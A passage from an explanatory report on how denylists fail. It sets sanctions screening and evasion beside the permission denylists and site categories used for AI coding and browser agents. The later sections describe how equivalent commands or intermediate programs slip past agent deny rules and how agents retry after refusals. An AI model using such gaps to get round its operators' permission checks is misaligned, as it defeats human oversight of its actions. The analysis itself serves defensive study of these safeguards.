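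If Belnikov sells 1 percent of Alder to an outsider before he is listed, the blocked share of Alder will be 49 percent when the listing comes, so Alder will not be blocked. Its stake in Birch will then no longer count toward Birch's blocked share, so Birch will not be blocked either. The sale only reduces Belnikov's economic interest in Birch from 17.5 percent to 17 percent. He may still be Alder's largest shareholder and have as much say in running it as before.

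Sanctioned owners can stay just below any fixed ownership threshold. If OFAC lowered its threshold to 25 percent, they could hold 24 percent. A lower threshold would make hiding harder, because an owner would have to give up more of the company or find more people to hold shares for him, but it would also block more companies in which the sanctioned party is a minor investor. The benefit of a fixed threshold is that two people with the same ownership records will agree on whether a company is blocked.

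OFAC advises caution with companies below its ownership threshold when blocked parties have a large minority stake or control the company by other means, partly because it may list such a company later. A US person also may not deal with a blocked party through an unblocked intermediary. Britain's basic test is broader and covers companies that a listed party either owns or controls. Control is harder to check than ownership because it can rest on a private agreement or a family relationship that no register records.

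The American rule used to be much easier to avoid. Cleary Gottlieb's *OFAC Issues New Guidance on Entities Owned by Blocked Persons* (2014) explains that before August 2014, OFAC did not add together the stakes of several blocked owners. Two listed people could each hold 49 percent of a company without the rule applying to it.

### How much ownership is hidden, and what changes after a listing

Sanctioned parties normally seem to own companies indirectly. *Framing and detecting EU targeted sanctions evasion and circumvention techniques* (Nicolazzo and Anastasio, 2024) searched corporate records for links between European companies and the people and organisations on the EU and US sanctions lists over the war in Ukraine. It examined links as they stood in December 2021, before the invasion gave many owners a reason to rearrange their holdings. It found 342 sanctioned parties with links to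 9,866 companies. Sanctioned parties held shares in 1,967 of these companies, and in 1,695 of the 1,967 they held them only through another company.

The researchers report control above 50 percent at every level of the chain for 1,871 companies, which they consider subject to sanctions by extension. That number appears to include chains that start with a sanctioned person's seat on a board, because the researchers count 6,403 links of this strength but only 2,374 shareholding links of any size. A board seat is not ownership under the US rule, so the rule would probably block fewer companies. Even so, several hundred sanctioned names led to thousands of companies that somebody had to investigate.

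Nicolazzo and Anastasio compared the ownership of eight companies before and after the 2022 sanctions. In three, a politician had transferred the company to relatives or an associate. The other five belonged to industrialists and businessmen, and their ownership changed in more elaborate ways. Shares passed to new companies, trustees or business partners until the final owner was hard to identify. The researchers picked cases that were relevant and fairly easy to trace, so the eight examples cannot show how common such changes are. The changes also don't prove evasion in every case, because an owner facing sanctions may genuinely sell.

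The accounting researcher Jinhwan Kim and colleagues traced 71 companies controlled by Russian oligarchs to about 1,800 affiliates in 100 countries, according to *Why Sanctions Failed to Restrain Russia's Oligarchs* (Gelfand, 2026). The oil company Rosneft reported 22 subsidiaries in its annual report, but the researchers found 632. The share of oligarch-affiliated companies registered in tax havens rose from 5 percent in 2009 to 30 percent in 2023.

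The first figure dates from five years before the 2014 sanctions over Crimea, so the two figures alone do not show how much of the rise came after the sanctions. The study provides better evidence by comparing sanctioned firms with each other. Those in EU countries that required companies to disclose their real owners increased their number of tax-haven subsidiaries by 55 to 200 percent relative to those that faced no such requirement. A disclosure rule in one country apparently encouraged owners to use another. Kim favours the same requirement in all countries. That would be effective if every country adopted it, but each one that stays out becomes more attractive to people with something to hide.

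Information can also disappear after a listing. Russia's company register was once unusually open about ownership, but OpenSanctions (2025), which compiles data on sanctioned parties, reports that much of this information has vanished from the files of sanctioned companies. Vendors' ownership databases depend on such records, which deteriorated just as they became important. OFSI mentioned the mid-2022 withdrawal of Russian register data when it explained why Apple Distribution should have asked more questions.

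The intermediaries may be easier to find than the owners. *Complex Systems of Secrecy* (2023) examined 26 Russian oligarchs who were sanctioned after the 2022 invasion and appear in a database of leaked offshore records. A few wealth management firms connected several of the oligarchs to many offshore companies and to one another. The firms that served the most sanctioned oligarchs tended to have the fewest clients overall. The study recommends sanctioning such firms. Their small size suggests that this would affect relatively few other clients. A list of sanctioned firms would still be a denylist, though, and the oligarchs could look for new managers.

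### When the transfer exists only on paper

Some owners get below 50 percent only on paper. OFAC's *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) describes an oligarch who transferred his private jet to a trust for his wife and kept flying in it. In another case, Vladimir Potanin, one of Russia's richest men, transferred a Cypriot company to four foundations in Liechtenstein, each benefiting one of his four young children. The United States listed Potanin in December 2022 and the company and foundations in June 2024. Before the second listing, OFAC had concluded that he retained an interest in the foundations and had stopped them from moving money through American financial institutions.

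A calculation based on the formal owners would have cleared those foundations. OFAC looks instead at "underlying practical and economic realities". Its warning signs include a sale at an unreasonable price, a transfer to a relative, a needlessly complicated structure, a transaction close to the listing date, and vague answers to questions about the former owner. No single sign is decisive, and the reader is supposed to consider all the circumstances.

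The law firm Davis Polk objects that this undermines the main virtue of the 50 percent rule. Companies had understood the rule as a clear test based on ownership alone, which covered fewer cases but gave them certainty. Now a company might pass the test and still be blocked because a sanctioned person can influence it or benefit from it. Many of the warning signs also have innocent explanations. Wealthy people often put money in trust for their children, and an honest seller who fears sanctions will sell around the time they are imposed. Davis Polk also complains that OFAC gives no example of how a company could resolve a warning sign and go ahead.

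Some of the firm's argument is persuasive, although the firm has an interest in the matter because its clients would pay for the extra checks. OFAC does limit the problem by directing its warning signs at property in which a blocked person had a documented earlier interest, and most companies have no such history. For those that do, a strict ownership test would let a sanctioned person keep using his jet by changing the name on the papers, so OFAC probably has to ask who really benefits. But no screening program can determine that from a payment message, and two careful lawyers may disagree about it.

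Sometimes the people handling the money already know that it belongs to a sanctioned party. In June 2025 OFAC imposed a penalty of almost $216 million on GVA Capital, a San Francisco investment firm, which had managed a sanctioned oligarch's money through his nephew between 2018 and 2021. OFAC found that the firm knew about the sanctions and knew that the nephew was acting for his uncle, so it would have learned nothing new from a complete ownership database.

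### Goods, exporters and the Affiliates Rule

Layering works for goods as well as money. An exporter may sell to a buyer in a country under no embargo, and the buyer may send the goods on. Komersant Ukrainian's *Third countries as transit points* reports on a February 2026 study of how sanctioned European goods reach Russia, conducted by the ifo Institute in Munich and the research network EconPol Europe. About 36 percent of the goods went through Turkey, 23 percent through China, 16 percent through Hong Kong and 10 percent through the United Arab Emirates. This trade has shrunk since the EU tightened its export bans in early 2024, but the ifo economist Feodora Teti does not believe it has stopped. The percentages don't show how many of the original sellers knew where their goods would end up.

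The US Commerce Department has its own denylist for exports, the Entity List. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security requires a licence to send certain American goods to organisations on the list. Until 2025 the restrictions covered a listed company and its branches but not a legally separate foreign subsidiary, unless the Bureau had listed the subsidiary too. A listed company could therefore set up a new company and buy through it. When the Bureau eventually listed the new company, the original one could set up another. The Bureau acknowledged in *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) that it had spent a lot of effort pursuing such companies.

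The new regulation, the Affiliates Rule, was issued at the end of September 2025 and adopted OFAC's 50 percent threshold. In the Bureau's own example, which resembles Alder and Birch, two listed companies own 35 and 15 percent of a third company, which brings it under the restrictions. A fourth company, half owned by the third, is restricted too. The Bureau also conceded that the government's combined screening list would no longer name every restricted company. Exporters would have to identify the rest themselves and would be strictly liable for mistakes.

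The rule also dealt with unknown ownership stakes. If an exporter knows that a listed company owns part of a customer but cannot determine how much, it must resolve the question, obtain a licence or find an exception that applies before making the sale. A significant minority stake is a warning sign that calls for further investigation. For customers whose ownership is unclear in this way, the Bureau replaced a denylist with default deny, so missing information stops a sale that would previously have gone ahead.

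The Bureau suspended the rule for a year from November 10, 2025, and said it would continue to evaluate the security and foreign policy interests involved (Federal Register, 2025). It estimated that the suspension would reduce licence applications by 245 over the year. That is a small number for such a broad rule, but it leaves out exporters who wouldn't have applied but would have spent money on ownership research or quietly dropped a customer.

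The rule was due to return in November 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extended the suspension to January 10, 2027. Until then, the Entity List's restrictions generally don't apply to a listed company's legally separate foreign subsidiary unless the Bureau lists the subsidiary too.

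## What does it cost to forbid everything that has not been approved?

Sanctions law also uses default deny in comprehensive embargoes, which forbid nearly all dealings with a country or territory. Anyone who wants to trade there needs official permission, called a licence, so the licences form an allowlist. A company in the embargoed country can't escape the ban by respelling its name or selling half its shares, because the ban doesn't depend on its name or owners. But the ban also blocks harmless business until someone approves it, and many people avoid even approved business.

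### Two kinds of licence

OFAC issues two kinds of licence. A general licence lets anyone who meets its terms carry out a category of transactions without applying. For instance, the Cuba regulations contain one for travel and other dealings directly connected with religious activities there. A specific licence covers a particular applicant's plans, and OFAC grants these case by case, according to the law firm Willkie.

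US persons, for example, currently may not export most goods or services to Iran without authorisation. General licences cover many foods, medicines and medical devices, and the rest need a specific licence. An American manufacturer that wants to sell a scanner to a hospital in Tehran has to check whether a general licence covers it. If none does, the manufacturer must apply to OFAC for a specific licence and wait for a decision.

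OFAC received only 13 applications to export farm goods, medicine or medical devices to Iran between October and December 2025, according to its *Report of Licensing Activities*. It made 13 decisions in the same period, some perhaps on older applications. It denied none, but issued only four licences and returned four applications without action. Two applicants received letters about general licences, possibly because they did not need a specific one. OFAC does not specify the other three outcomes.

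Export Compliance Daily's *Iranian Americans Facing OFAC Licensing Delays for Iran Property Sales* (2024) describes a law firm's complaint that its clients' property in Iran loses value while they wait for permission to sell it. Some owners avoid applying at all, which keeps American assets in Iran, the opposite of what the sanctions are meant to do. The article gives no waiting times, so the cost of delay is hard to measure. The firm also has an interest in faster licensing, and its clients are not a representative sample.

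A newer American rule uses default deny for advanced computer chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the Commerce Department restored licence requirements for several groups of countries on November 19, 2026. It also extended them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk that buyers there would pass chips on. In those five countries, the rule exempts qualifying end users with American headquarters or an American parent company, as long as the exporter reports the transaction. An American company's data centre in Malaysia may therefore receive chips without a licence when a Malaysian competitor needs one. The exemption spares the government many applications, but it uses nationality as a proxy for trustworthiness.

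### Trade that no rule had banned

One of the most detailed measurements of lost lawful trade covers exports to Russia. The United States, the EU and seven other authorities banned these exports product by product rather than imposing a comprehensive embargo, so exporters faced a denylist. In *Threat of Sanctions*, Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025) matched Russian customs records with the products each authority had sanctioned and the month each ban began.

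The researchers examined products that some sanctioning countries had banned and others had not. For example, if the EU had banned a type of pump and Japan had not, Japanese pumps of that type would be legal but at high risk of a future ban. The researchers followed such imports through December 2023 and compared changes in them with changes in other imports, a method called difference-in-differences.

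Imports that were legal but threatened with sanctions fell too. Egorov and colleagues estimate that the sanctions added after April 2022, together with the threat of more, reduced Russia's imports by almost $36 billion over 2022 and 2023, about a month and a half of imports at the 2021 rate. Two-thirds of the loss, about $24 billion, was trade that the sanctions never covered. Each of these flows shrank less than the sanctioned ones, but they made up a much larger share of Russia's imports.

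The researchers attribute the decline to the threat of further sanctions, and two of their checks support this. Imports that later came under sanctions fell more than those that never did, and the effect on unsanctioned trade weakened in later waves, when companies could better predict what governments would ban. The governments made that threat deliberately, so they might count some of the $24 billion as a success, but exporters who gave up legal sales still lost the business.

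This study cannot isolate how much of the decline came from banks. Its statistical model removes the effect of anything that affected all of one country's exports to Russia in the same month, including financial sanctions. If Japanese banks had refused every payment from Russia, the estimate would exclude the effect, but if they had refused only payments for pumps, the estimate would combine it with the effect of the pump makers' own caution.

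The same comparison would be harder for a full embargo, which leaves little unrestricted trade to compare with. There is some evidence, though, that exemptions from US sanctions often fail in practice. *Strengthen US Sanctions by Enabling Regularized Use of Humanitarian Exemptions*, an article in the Journal of World Trade, starts by observing that shipments of food and medicine have not materialised despite efforts to exempt them.

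### Why banks refuse permitted payments

A licence lifts the legal ban, but the buyer still has to find banks willing to handle the payment. Overcompliance means avoiding more than the law forbids. One common form is de-risking, in which a bank restricts or drops a whole group of customers instead of judging each one.

Suppose a bank earns $5,000 a year from an aid group's account and fears the maximum US penalty of $377,700 for one mistaken payment. On those figures alone, the bank expects to lose money by keeping the account if it puts the yearly chance of that penalty above 1.3 percent. Most penalties are far below the maximum, but the bank must also pay for extra checks and worry about its reputation. If it closes the account, it loses $5,000 a year, and the people who needed the aid bear most of the harm.

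An international payment may also pass through several banks, and any of them can stop it. If four banks handle a payment and each independently accepts 80 percent of such payments, only 41 percent will arrive. CSIS's *Safeguarding Humanitarian Action*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, notes that aid groups often have no access to the banks in the middle of the chain. The groups cannot easily explain the law to those banks.

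The International Peace Institute (2019) reported that aid groups had no banking channel for North Korea. In an interview study published by Caritas (2023), aid organisations said that banks often refused payments for projects in North Korea or Syria. Suppliers and staff were paid late, which in extreme cases put staff in danger. Most of the organisations working in the two countries also had trouble moving goods across the border, including long waits for licences. These interviews describe how the damage happens but do not measure how much aid failed to arrive.

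### The UN's exemption for aid

UN asset freezes are formally denylists, since they apply to listed parties. But where a listed group governs territory, almost any work there can involve paying it. The Global Observatory's *One Year On* (2023) cites Yemen and north-west Syria, where aid organisations cannot avoid paying utility taxes on their offices or social security taxes for their staff. A strict reading of the denylist would therefore forbid most aid to the people who live there.

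In December 2022, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 2664, which exempts some aid from asset freezes but not from other sanctions. Debarre (2024) explains in *Safeguarding Humanitarian Action from the Unintended Effects of Sanctions* that the resolution permits payments, goods and services that are necessary for timely humanitarian aid or that support other basic needs. The exemption covers only certain organisations, such as UN agencies and charities that take part in UN response plans, and they must make reasonable efforts to minimise any benefit to sanctioned parties. Qualifying organisations do not have to apply, so the exemption works like a general licence.

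The United States implemented the resolution through general licences across its sanctions programmes. OFAC describes four categories: official US government business, the work of certain international organisations, certain humanitarian activities of charities, and food and medicine for individuals' personal use. The EU has added exemptions to 34 of its 41 sanctions programmes, 31 of them in the resolution's exact words.

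These changes restored some lawful activity. CSIS describes a bank that was withholding an aid group's payments for work in Yemen. After the group went through the resolution and the US licences with the bank's compliance chief, the bank approved the payment. Debarre reports that money-transfer companies in Libya and north-west Syria began to accept aid groups they had previously turned away. In Afghanistan, under a similar exemption from 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross was able to support 33 hospitals serving 26 million people.

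The Norwegian Refugee Council, a large aid organisation, told Debarre's institute that banks investigated 40 percent fewer of its payments in the months after the resolution, but it then reported a 300 percent rise in de-risking as of November 2023. The two figures may not measure the same thing, because Debarre applies the 40 percent to investigations of payments and CSIS applies it to de-risking in general. If they do, the problem ended up 2.4 times as large as before the resolution. CSIS links the later rise to new outbreaks of conflict, while Debarre also suspects the practices of some intermediary banks.

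One organisation's experience cannot show what the resolution achieved overall. The Global Observatory points out that the harm done by a particular set of sanctions was already difficult to identify, and that attributing an improvement to the exemption alone is no easier. Banks must also follow rules against money laundering and terrorist financing that have no such exemption, so they may remain cautious even when sanctions law is clear.

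Banks can take many years to change their habits. One aid organisation told Debarre's institute that an exemption from the Somalia sanctions, adopted in 2010, had only recently changed behaviour as intended. Snyder (2025), in *The Limits of UN Security Council Resolution 2664*, a Stimson Center commentary based partly on interviews with UN officials and aid workers, found that businesses were still withdrawing entirely from sanctioned places. Some aid agencies were withdrawing too, often because they lacked the legal expertise to work out what the rules allowed.

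Because some governments feared that the exemption would let aid money reach terrorists, the Security Council at first applied it to the sanctions on Islamic State and al-Qaida for only two years. By late 2024, according to The Global Observatory's *An Indefinite Humanitarian Carve-out for the ISIL/al-Qaida UN Sanctions Regime* (2024), aid organisations, states and UN sanctions experts had reported no evidence of diversion or of a significant increase in incidental benefits to listed groups. The Council then extended the exemption indefinitely.

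That is reassuring, but aid organisations have an interest in the answer, and a lack of reports is weaker evidence than an audit. The Council also knew that the exemption would let some money reach listed authorities, who may collect taxes from aid groups. It accepted this small, visible flow of money because the strict rule would have kept aid from people the sanctions were not aimed at.

### Licences that expire and customers already cleared

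Governments can also widen general licences for ordinary business. In 2026 OFAC licensed a wide range of oil and gas dealings with Venezuela's state oil company. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) calls this the most significant easing of the Venezuela sanctions in years. In April 2026 OFAC also licensed financial services involving certain Venezuelan banks, which addresses part of the payment problem.

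Other licences are narrow and brief. OFAC's *Selected General Licenses Issued* includes one from March 2026 for Iranian oil that was already on ships by March 20, and a Russian licence for oil already at sea ran only until May 16. These licences make more trade lawful, but this report has no measurement of how much trade resumed. The broad licences are also designed to let money reach a sanctioned state company. A short licence limits those payments, but a bank has to stop them on the day the licence expires.

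Mondaq's *New OFSI Decision Gives Best Guidance Yet on Sanctions Due Diligence* describes an American bank that put a customer on its false hit list of cleared parties because a general licence covered the customer's business, then left the customer on the list after the licence ended. GW Thompson Law adds that the bank processed a payment even though another financial institution had flagged it, and that several more payments followed. OFAC found a violation.

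GW Thompson Law describes a similar problem at the New York branch of Banco do Brasil. The branch's software flagged a company whose name included "Isfahan", an Iranian city. The company was a customer of the bank's Brazilian affiliate, and the branch added it to a list of cleared parties, which allowed sanctions violations. The alert had looked like a coincidence of names, which is the usual reason for clearing an alert.

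OFAC's *False Hit Lists Guidance*, issued in October 2015 alongside the finding against the American bank, does not discourage such lists, but suggests that banks review them periodically and update them when a general licence ends. If OFAC adds or changes an SDN List entry that resembles a cleared name, the old clearance should not suppress the new alert. A meaningful change in a customer's owner, address or business should also trigger a review.

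Lists of cleared customers spare innocent people repeated delays, but a bank that doesn't record why it cleared someone can miss when the clearance should end. A customer cleared because he is not the man on the sanctions list may stay cleared for decades, while a clearance based on a licence is valid only until the licence ends. If the bank stores each reason with an expiry date or a condition, its software can restore the alert when that reason no longer holds. An agent's user creates much the same problem by saving a broad permission for one task, because the permission can remain after the task is done.

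### Checking accounts instead of payments

Since January 9, 2025, *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024) has required banks that offer instant euro payments to check their customers against asset-freeze lists every day. It also forbids them to check the payer and payee against those lists again during an instant payment. A bank's customers thus become something like a list of cleared parties, except that the bank must renew each clearance daily.

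The regulation was meant to prevent needless rejections and give banks more legal certainty. EU law had never specified how to carry out these checks, so practices differed between banks. The regulation requires national law to set a maximum fine of at least 10 percent of a company's annual turnover for breaching the new duty.

The most detailed objections come from the German Banking Industry Committee's *Comments on Article 5d (sanctions screening) of the proposal for a regulation* (2023), written on behalf of about 1,700 banks before the EU adopted the rule. The committee agreed that customer checks could reduce false alerts but warned of a "security loophole". A payment filter holds a flagged payment until someone has reviewed it, but a customer check leaves the account open during the review, because wrongly blocking a whole account seriously affects the customer and exposes the bank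 to liability.

Suppose the EU lists the fictional Tomas Belnikov on a Friday. The committee said that new entries reach German banks' systems the next day at the earliest, and that staff review possible matches only on working days. Belnikov could spend the weekend emptying his account through transfers that take seconds. The committee proposed a daily limit on such transfers to reduce this risk. The adopted regulation lets customers set limits on their own accounts, but Belnikov could lift his at any time.

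The committee also asked for two working days to apply new listings. The adopted text still requires an immediate check, but a bank may have no reviewer working on a Saturday to do it. The banks had an interest in a looser deadline because they would pay the fines, but the gap they described seems real, and it follows from moving the check away from the payment.

The two checks also use different information. According to the committee, a payment filter compares the payer, the payee, their banks and the reference text with the lists. A customer check covers the account holder, the people authorised to sign for the account and its beneficial owner (the person who ultimately owns the money). The customer check is therefore better at finding a listed owner behind an unlisted company, but it does not show what a payment is for, which matters for trade bans. The regulation lets banks keep screening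 payments for purposes outside its scope.

This exception may weaken the benefit. A bank that still screens instant payments against OFAC's list will keep stopping people whose names resemble those on it, and many of the listed names are also on the EU's list. In a 2025 survey reported in Finextra's *Banks expect to lose millions in interest due to Sepa Instant*, over half of the banks saw a surge in instant payments rejected because of sanctions screening. Most put the increase at 30 to 50 percent. The survey came from a technology vendor, and rejections would rise with the number of instant payments even if the rejection rate stayed the same.

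According to Vixio's *EBA Delays Instant Payments Reporting Enforcement Until 2026* (2025), banks' first standardised reports, originally due in April 2025, were postponed to 2026. The regulation requires them to include data from October 2022 onward, so it should be possible to compare rejection rates before and after the change to daily checks. The European Commission has until October 9, 2028 to assess whether the daily check has prevented needless rejections. The rejection figures will not include how many listed customers emptied their accounts before a bank blocked them.

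## Do denylists of agent actions fail in the same way?

Denylists of agent actions mostly fail in the same way as sanctions software, which checks how a name is written although the risk depends on who is behind it. An agent's denylist checks the text of a command, but the harm depends on what the command does.

| Sanctions screening | Agent permission check | How the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| A customer's name | The text of a command | The text only stands in for the person or effect that matters |
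| An alias or another spelling | Another command with the same effect | An entry covers some forms and leaves out others |
| A shell company | An intermediate program | The check covers the company or program in the request, but not the owner or action behind it |
| A reviewer who clears alerts | A user who approves requests | Nearly every item is harmless, so approving becomes a habit |

The analogy in the second row is weaker than it looks. An alias usually resembles the listed name, so fuzzy matching helps banks. But two commands with the same effect may have no letters in common, and commands that look similar can do opposite things. For example, `git push` sends changes to a shared server and `git pull` fetches them, yet the pair scores 75 under the edit-distance formula. A command missing from a denylist is therefore more like Okko, whose sanctioned owner Apple could not have identified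 from the name, than like a misspelled customer name.

The problem in the third row is that one program can start another. According to UT Austin lecture slides on agent permissions, rules of this kind "govern tool calls, not the processes they start".

The fourth row matters because a command that the denylist misses may still reach the ask-list. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 percent of approval requests. Chen and Lin take this as a sign that people approve without thinking. They may be right, but if nearly all requests are harmless, a careful user would accept nearly all of them too. The figure doesn't show how many harmful requests users let through.

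### One effect, many commands

Chen and Lin define an operation by the change it leaves on the computer. If a file existed before a command ran and is gone afterwards, the command deleted it. Two commands that leave the same change perform the same operation, even if they work differently. A deny rule checks only the text of the command and its arguments (the file names and options that follow it).

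Let $E$ be the set of all commands on a computer that perform some operation, and let $L$ be the set of commands that a denylist blocks. The list fully blocks the operation if it blocks at least one such command and

$$E \subseteq L.$$

It incompletely blocks the operation if it stops some of those commands but not all of them:

$$E \cap L \neq \emptyset \quad \text{and} \quad E \not\subseteq L.$$

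A denylist that names the usual deletion command but omits another is incomplete in this sense, even if the omitted command has no flaw and the software applies the list exactly as its developers intended.

A denylist can also block harmless actions. The same command might delete a temporary folder in one project and the only copy of a customer's records in another. Blocking it in the first project is like stopping an innocent person who shares a name with someone on a sanctions list, because the command matches the entry but does no harm.

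Chen and Lin ignore any operation that a list doesn't block at all. They assume its writer did not want to block it, but they had no way to ask. If someone blocks a command because it deletes files, and the command can also copy files, Chen and Lin's method may treat copying as something that person wanted to block. Some of the gaps they count may therefore not have mattered to the person who wrote the list.

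### What Chen and Lin measured

One study collected 1,709 denylists from public GitHub projects, written for Claude Code, Codex and the open-source agent OpenCode. The lists contained 13,332 rules. The study covered seven file operations: reading, writing, creating, deleting, copying, changing permissions and changing owner.

To look for missing commands, the researchers gave an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the documentation for each command and asked which of the seven operations the command could perform. Their software ran each suggestion on test files in a sandbox and checked whether it made the intended change. If it did not, the model got up to five chances to correct it. These tests kept incorrect suggestions out of the results, but the model may have missed commands that do work.

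For each operation, Chen and Lin examined the denylists that blocked at least one command that could perform it. Depending on the operation, between 69.0 and 98.6 percent of those lists failed to block at least one other command that could do the same thing. This failure rate stayed above 46.2 percent for every agent and above 44.4 percent for projects at every level of popularity. The most popular projects sometimes had lower failure rates, but only 11 of the lists came from that group, so the comparison is weak.

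Chen and Lin's percentages are the share of lists with any gap at all, whether a list missed one rare command or two hundred. The FCA's tests instead measured how often firms' sanctions software recognised an altered name. Nearly every sanctions filter would also fail by Chen and Lin's standard, since almost any threshold lets some spelling through.

To block file reading fully, an author would have to add an average of 217 commands to a denylist, compared with 54 for deleting files and 3 for changing their permissions. This suggests that a complete list may be practical for a narrow operation. Another part of the paper groups only 144 commands across all seven operations, so the 217 may include some commands more than once, in different forms.

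These counts come from one standard Linux installation, and each program a developer installs can add more commands. The study also left out network operations, including sending private data to an outsider, which is one of the things attackers would most want to do.

### Why authors leave commands out

Chen and Lin tested three explanations. The first is that authors do not know the rarer commands. Using a popularity ranking from Debian, a version of Linux, they found that less popular commands were more likely to be missing. This held for every operation except deletion, where popularity made almost no difference.

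The second explanation is that authors deliberately leave off commands with several uses, because blocking them would stop too much ordinary work. Commands that could perform more than one of the seven operations were missing from a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for commands that could perform only one. The difference is statistically significant, but it is weaker evidence about motives. A command with several abilities has several chances to count as missing, so it would probably be counted as missing from more lists even if no author had left it off on purpose.

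Still, the explanation is plausible. Someone who leaves a useful command off a denylist accepts more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms, as a bank does when it raises its matching threshold.

Chen and Lin reject the third explanation, that a command's apparent purpose hides its dangerous ability. Lists omitted 40.1 percent of commands whose short help pages mention an operation, compared with 5.7 percent of commands whose pages do not. They conclude that most missing commands have openly documented abilities.

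That conclusion depends on the sizes of the groups, much as the share of false sanctions alerts depends on the base rate. If 50 commands mentioned an operation and 950 did not, the first group would supply 20 missing commands and the second 54. The real group sizes may well be different, but the two percentages alone do not rule out hidden abilities as a common cause.

Sanctions law deals with hidden owners through the 50 percent rule. The equivalent for an agent is a rule based on an action's effects. In Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic has a second AI model judge "the real-world impact of an action, rather than just the surface text".

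Even this design needs a list of saved permissions that are broad enough to let the agent run any code. When a user turns on auto mode, the software suspends the permissions on the list so that the model can check those commands. Anthropic based the list on real use and concedes that "any list will inevitably be incomplete". Chen and Lin found an omission and reported it to the company.

### Blocking whole categories of websites

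A category seems to avoid the problem, because one word such as "gambling" can cover thousands of websites without anyone having to name them. Several browser agents, which operate websites on a user's behalf, have such categories.

The table shows the default settings for individual users of four current products. The entries for Claude come from Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* and *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*. The others come from Microsoft's help page for its Edge browser, Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* and OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*.

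| Browser agent | Sites it will not open | Sites where it asks or wants supervision | Purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome | Adult and pirated content | Financial sites | Prohibited |
| Copilot in Edge | Adult content, gambling and content against Microsoft's policies | Banking and email | Asks the user to supervise |
| Gemini in Chrome | No category named | Sites with highly sensitive financial or health data | Asks the user to complete the payment |
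| ChatGPT cloud browser | No category named | Every new site | Asks for confirmation |

The developers disagree even on an action as common as a purchase. OpenAI has also changed its approach. Its *ChatGPT agent* describes an earlier product, now withdrawn, that had a built-in blocklist of restricted sites. OpenAI has closed its Atlas browser too (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year*).

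To decide which sites belong to a category, a developer can keep a list, have a model classify each page, or do both. A list of gambling sites, like any other denylist, can miss some. Anthropic says it is unlikely to have captured every site in its categories and asks users to report omissions. A model can classify sites that nobody has listed, but it can also misclassify them.

Google uses both methods. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) explains that the agent must get the user's confirmation before it opens banking and medical sites on a fixed list. Protection is less certain for purchases, messages and other consequential actions. Parker writes only that the agent "will try to pause" before these, and that Google is still improving its handling of edge cases and grey areas. Google also warns of the opposite error, in which Gemini asks the user to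 take over a step it can normally do itself.

Some of the boundaries are unclear even to people. A supermarket may offer a credit card, and a video game may sell random prizes for money. If a developer classifies the supermarket as a financial site, the agent will interrupt the weekly shop to ask for permission. If not, the agent may open a page showing someone's card balance without asking first. Actions are no easier to classify. A free trial that starts charging after a month might or might not count as a purchase. A site can also add a payment service after someone has classified it, just as a company can change owners after a bank has screened it.

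Developers sometimes move a category from one list to another. When Anthropic first tested Claude in Chrome with 1,000 users, it blocked financial sites, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude extension runs in Google Chrome*. According to Anthropic's safety page, the agent now asks for permission on those sites. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome troubleshooting* still lists banking, investment and cryptocurrency sites as blocked. That page is probably out of date, but someone who read only that page would expect the agent to be blocked on sites where it now asks for permission.

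A rule for a web address needs no fuzzy matching and avoids the confusion that arises when two men are both called Tomas Belnikov. OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* describes a similar approach for desktop programs. A rule for an ordinary Windows program relies on its verified publisher and product details because a filename alone is not enough, much as a bank checks a company's registration number. Exact identification prevents mistaken identity, but it does not reveal what the agent will do once the site or program is open.

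Microsoft uses a denylist for consumers, but the workplace version of its Edge agent opens only sites that the employer has authorised, according to *Configure browsing with Copilot*. If an employer both authorises and blocks a site, the block applies. Anthropic also advises organisations to start with a restrictive allowlist and expand it later. An employer can often name the sites its staff need for their jobs, which would be much harder for someone using an agent at home.

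### Agents can retry in seconds

BNP Paribas rewrote its blocked Cuban payments and sent the money again. An agent can likewise try another command within seconds of a refusal. It may do this without trying to evade the rules, because agents are useful largely for their ability to find another way when the first one fails.

If each attempt had a 5 percent chance of getting past a list, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 14 percent after three attempts and 64 percent after twenty. Real attempts are not independent, and an agent that learned from each refusal would succeed more often.

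Anthropic limits the number of refusals in auto mode, where the second model makes the decisions. After a refusal, the agent is told to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in one session, the software stops the agent and refers the matter to the user, or ends the process if no user is present. Anthropic's browser agent similarly goes back to asking permission for each step if it is blocked repeatedly. Such limits are less effective for a bank, because a sender it has refused can go to another bank, while an operator can count all the attempts its agent makes.

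Fast retries also make false positives less harmful. According to Anthropic, an agent that the model stops by mistake usually needs only one retry to find another way. A bank customer stopped by mistake may wait for days.

### Operators can remove an ability

A bank can turn a customer away but can't control what he does elsewhere, whereas whoever runs an agent decides which tools, accounts and passwords it has.

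According to Anthropic's documentation, a deny rule in Claude Code can block certain commands, or it can name a whole tool, which removes that tool. OpenAI lets companies turn off its coding agent's use of websites or desktop programs, and employees cannot override this.

Removing an agent's terminal avoids the difficulty that Chen and Lin describe. The agent can no longer run any terminal command that deletes a file, including those the operator has never heard of. It also loses the commands that run tests and install software, which severely limits a coding agent.

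Removing a narrower capability leaves the agent more useful. OpenAI's cloud browser runs on a separate computer and does not share the sign-ins on the user's own device. If the user has never signed in to a bank in that browser, the agent has no signed-in bank account to misuse. But an operator can still overlook another way for the agent to get access. Microsoft prevents its consumer agent from reading saved passwords, but the agent can use the browser's cookies, so it is automatically signed in to sites where the user already is.

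### Four causes of dangerous actions

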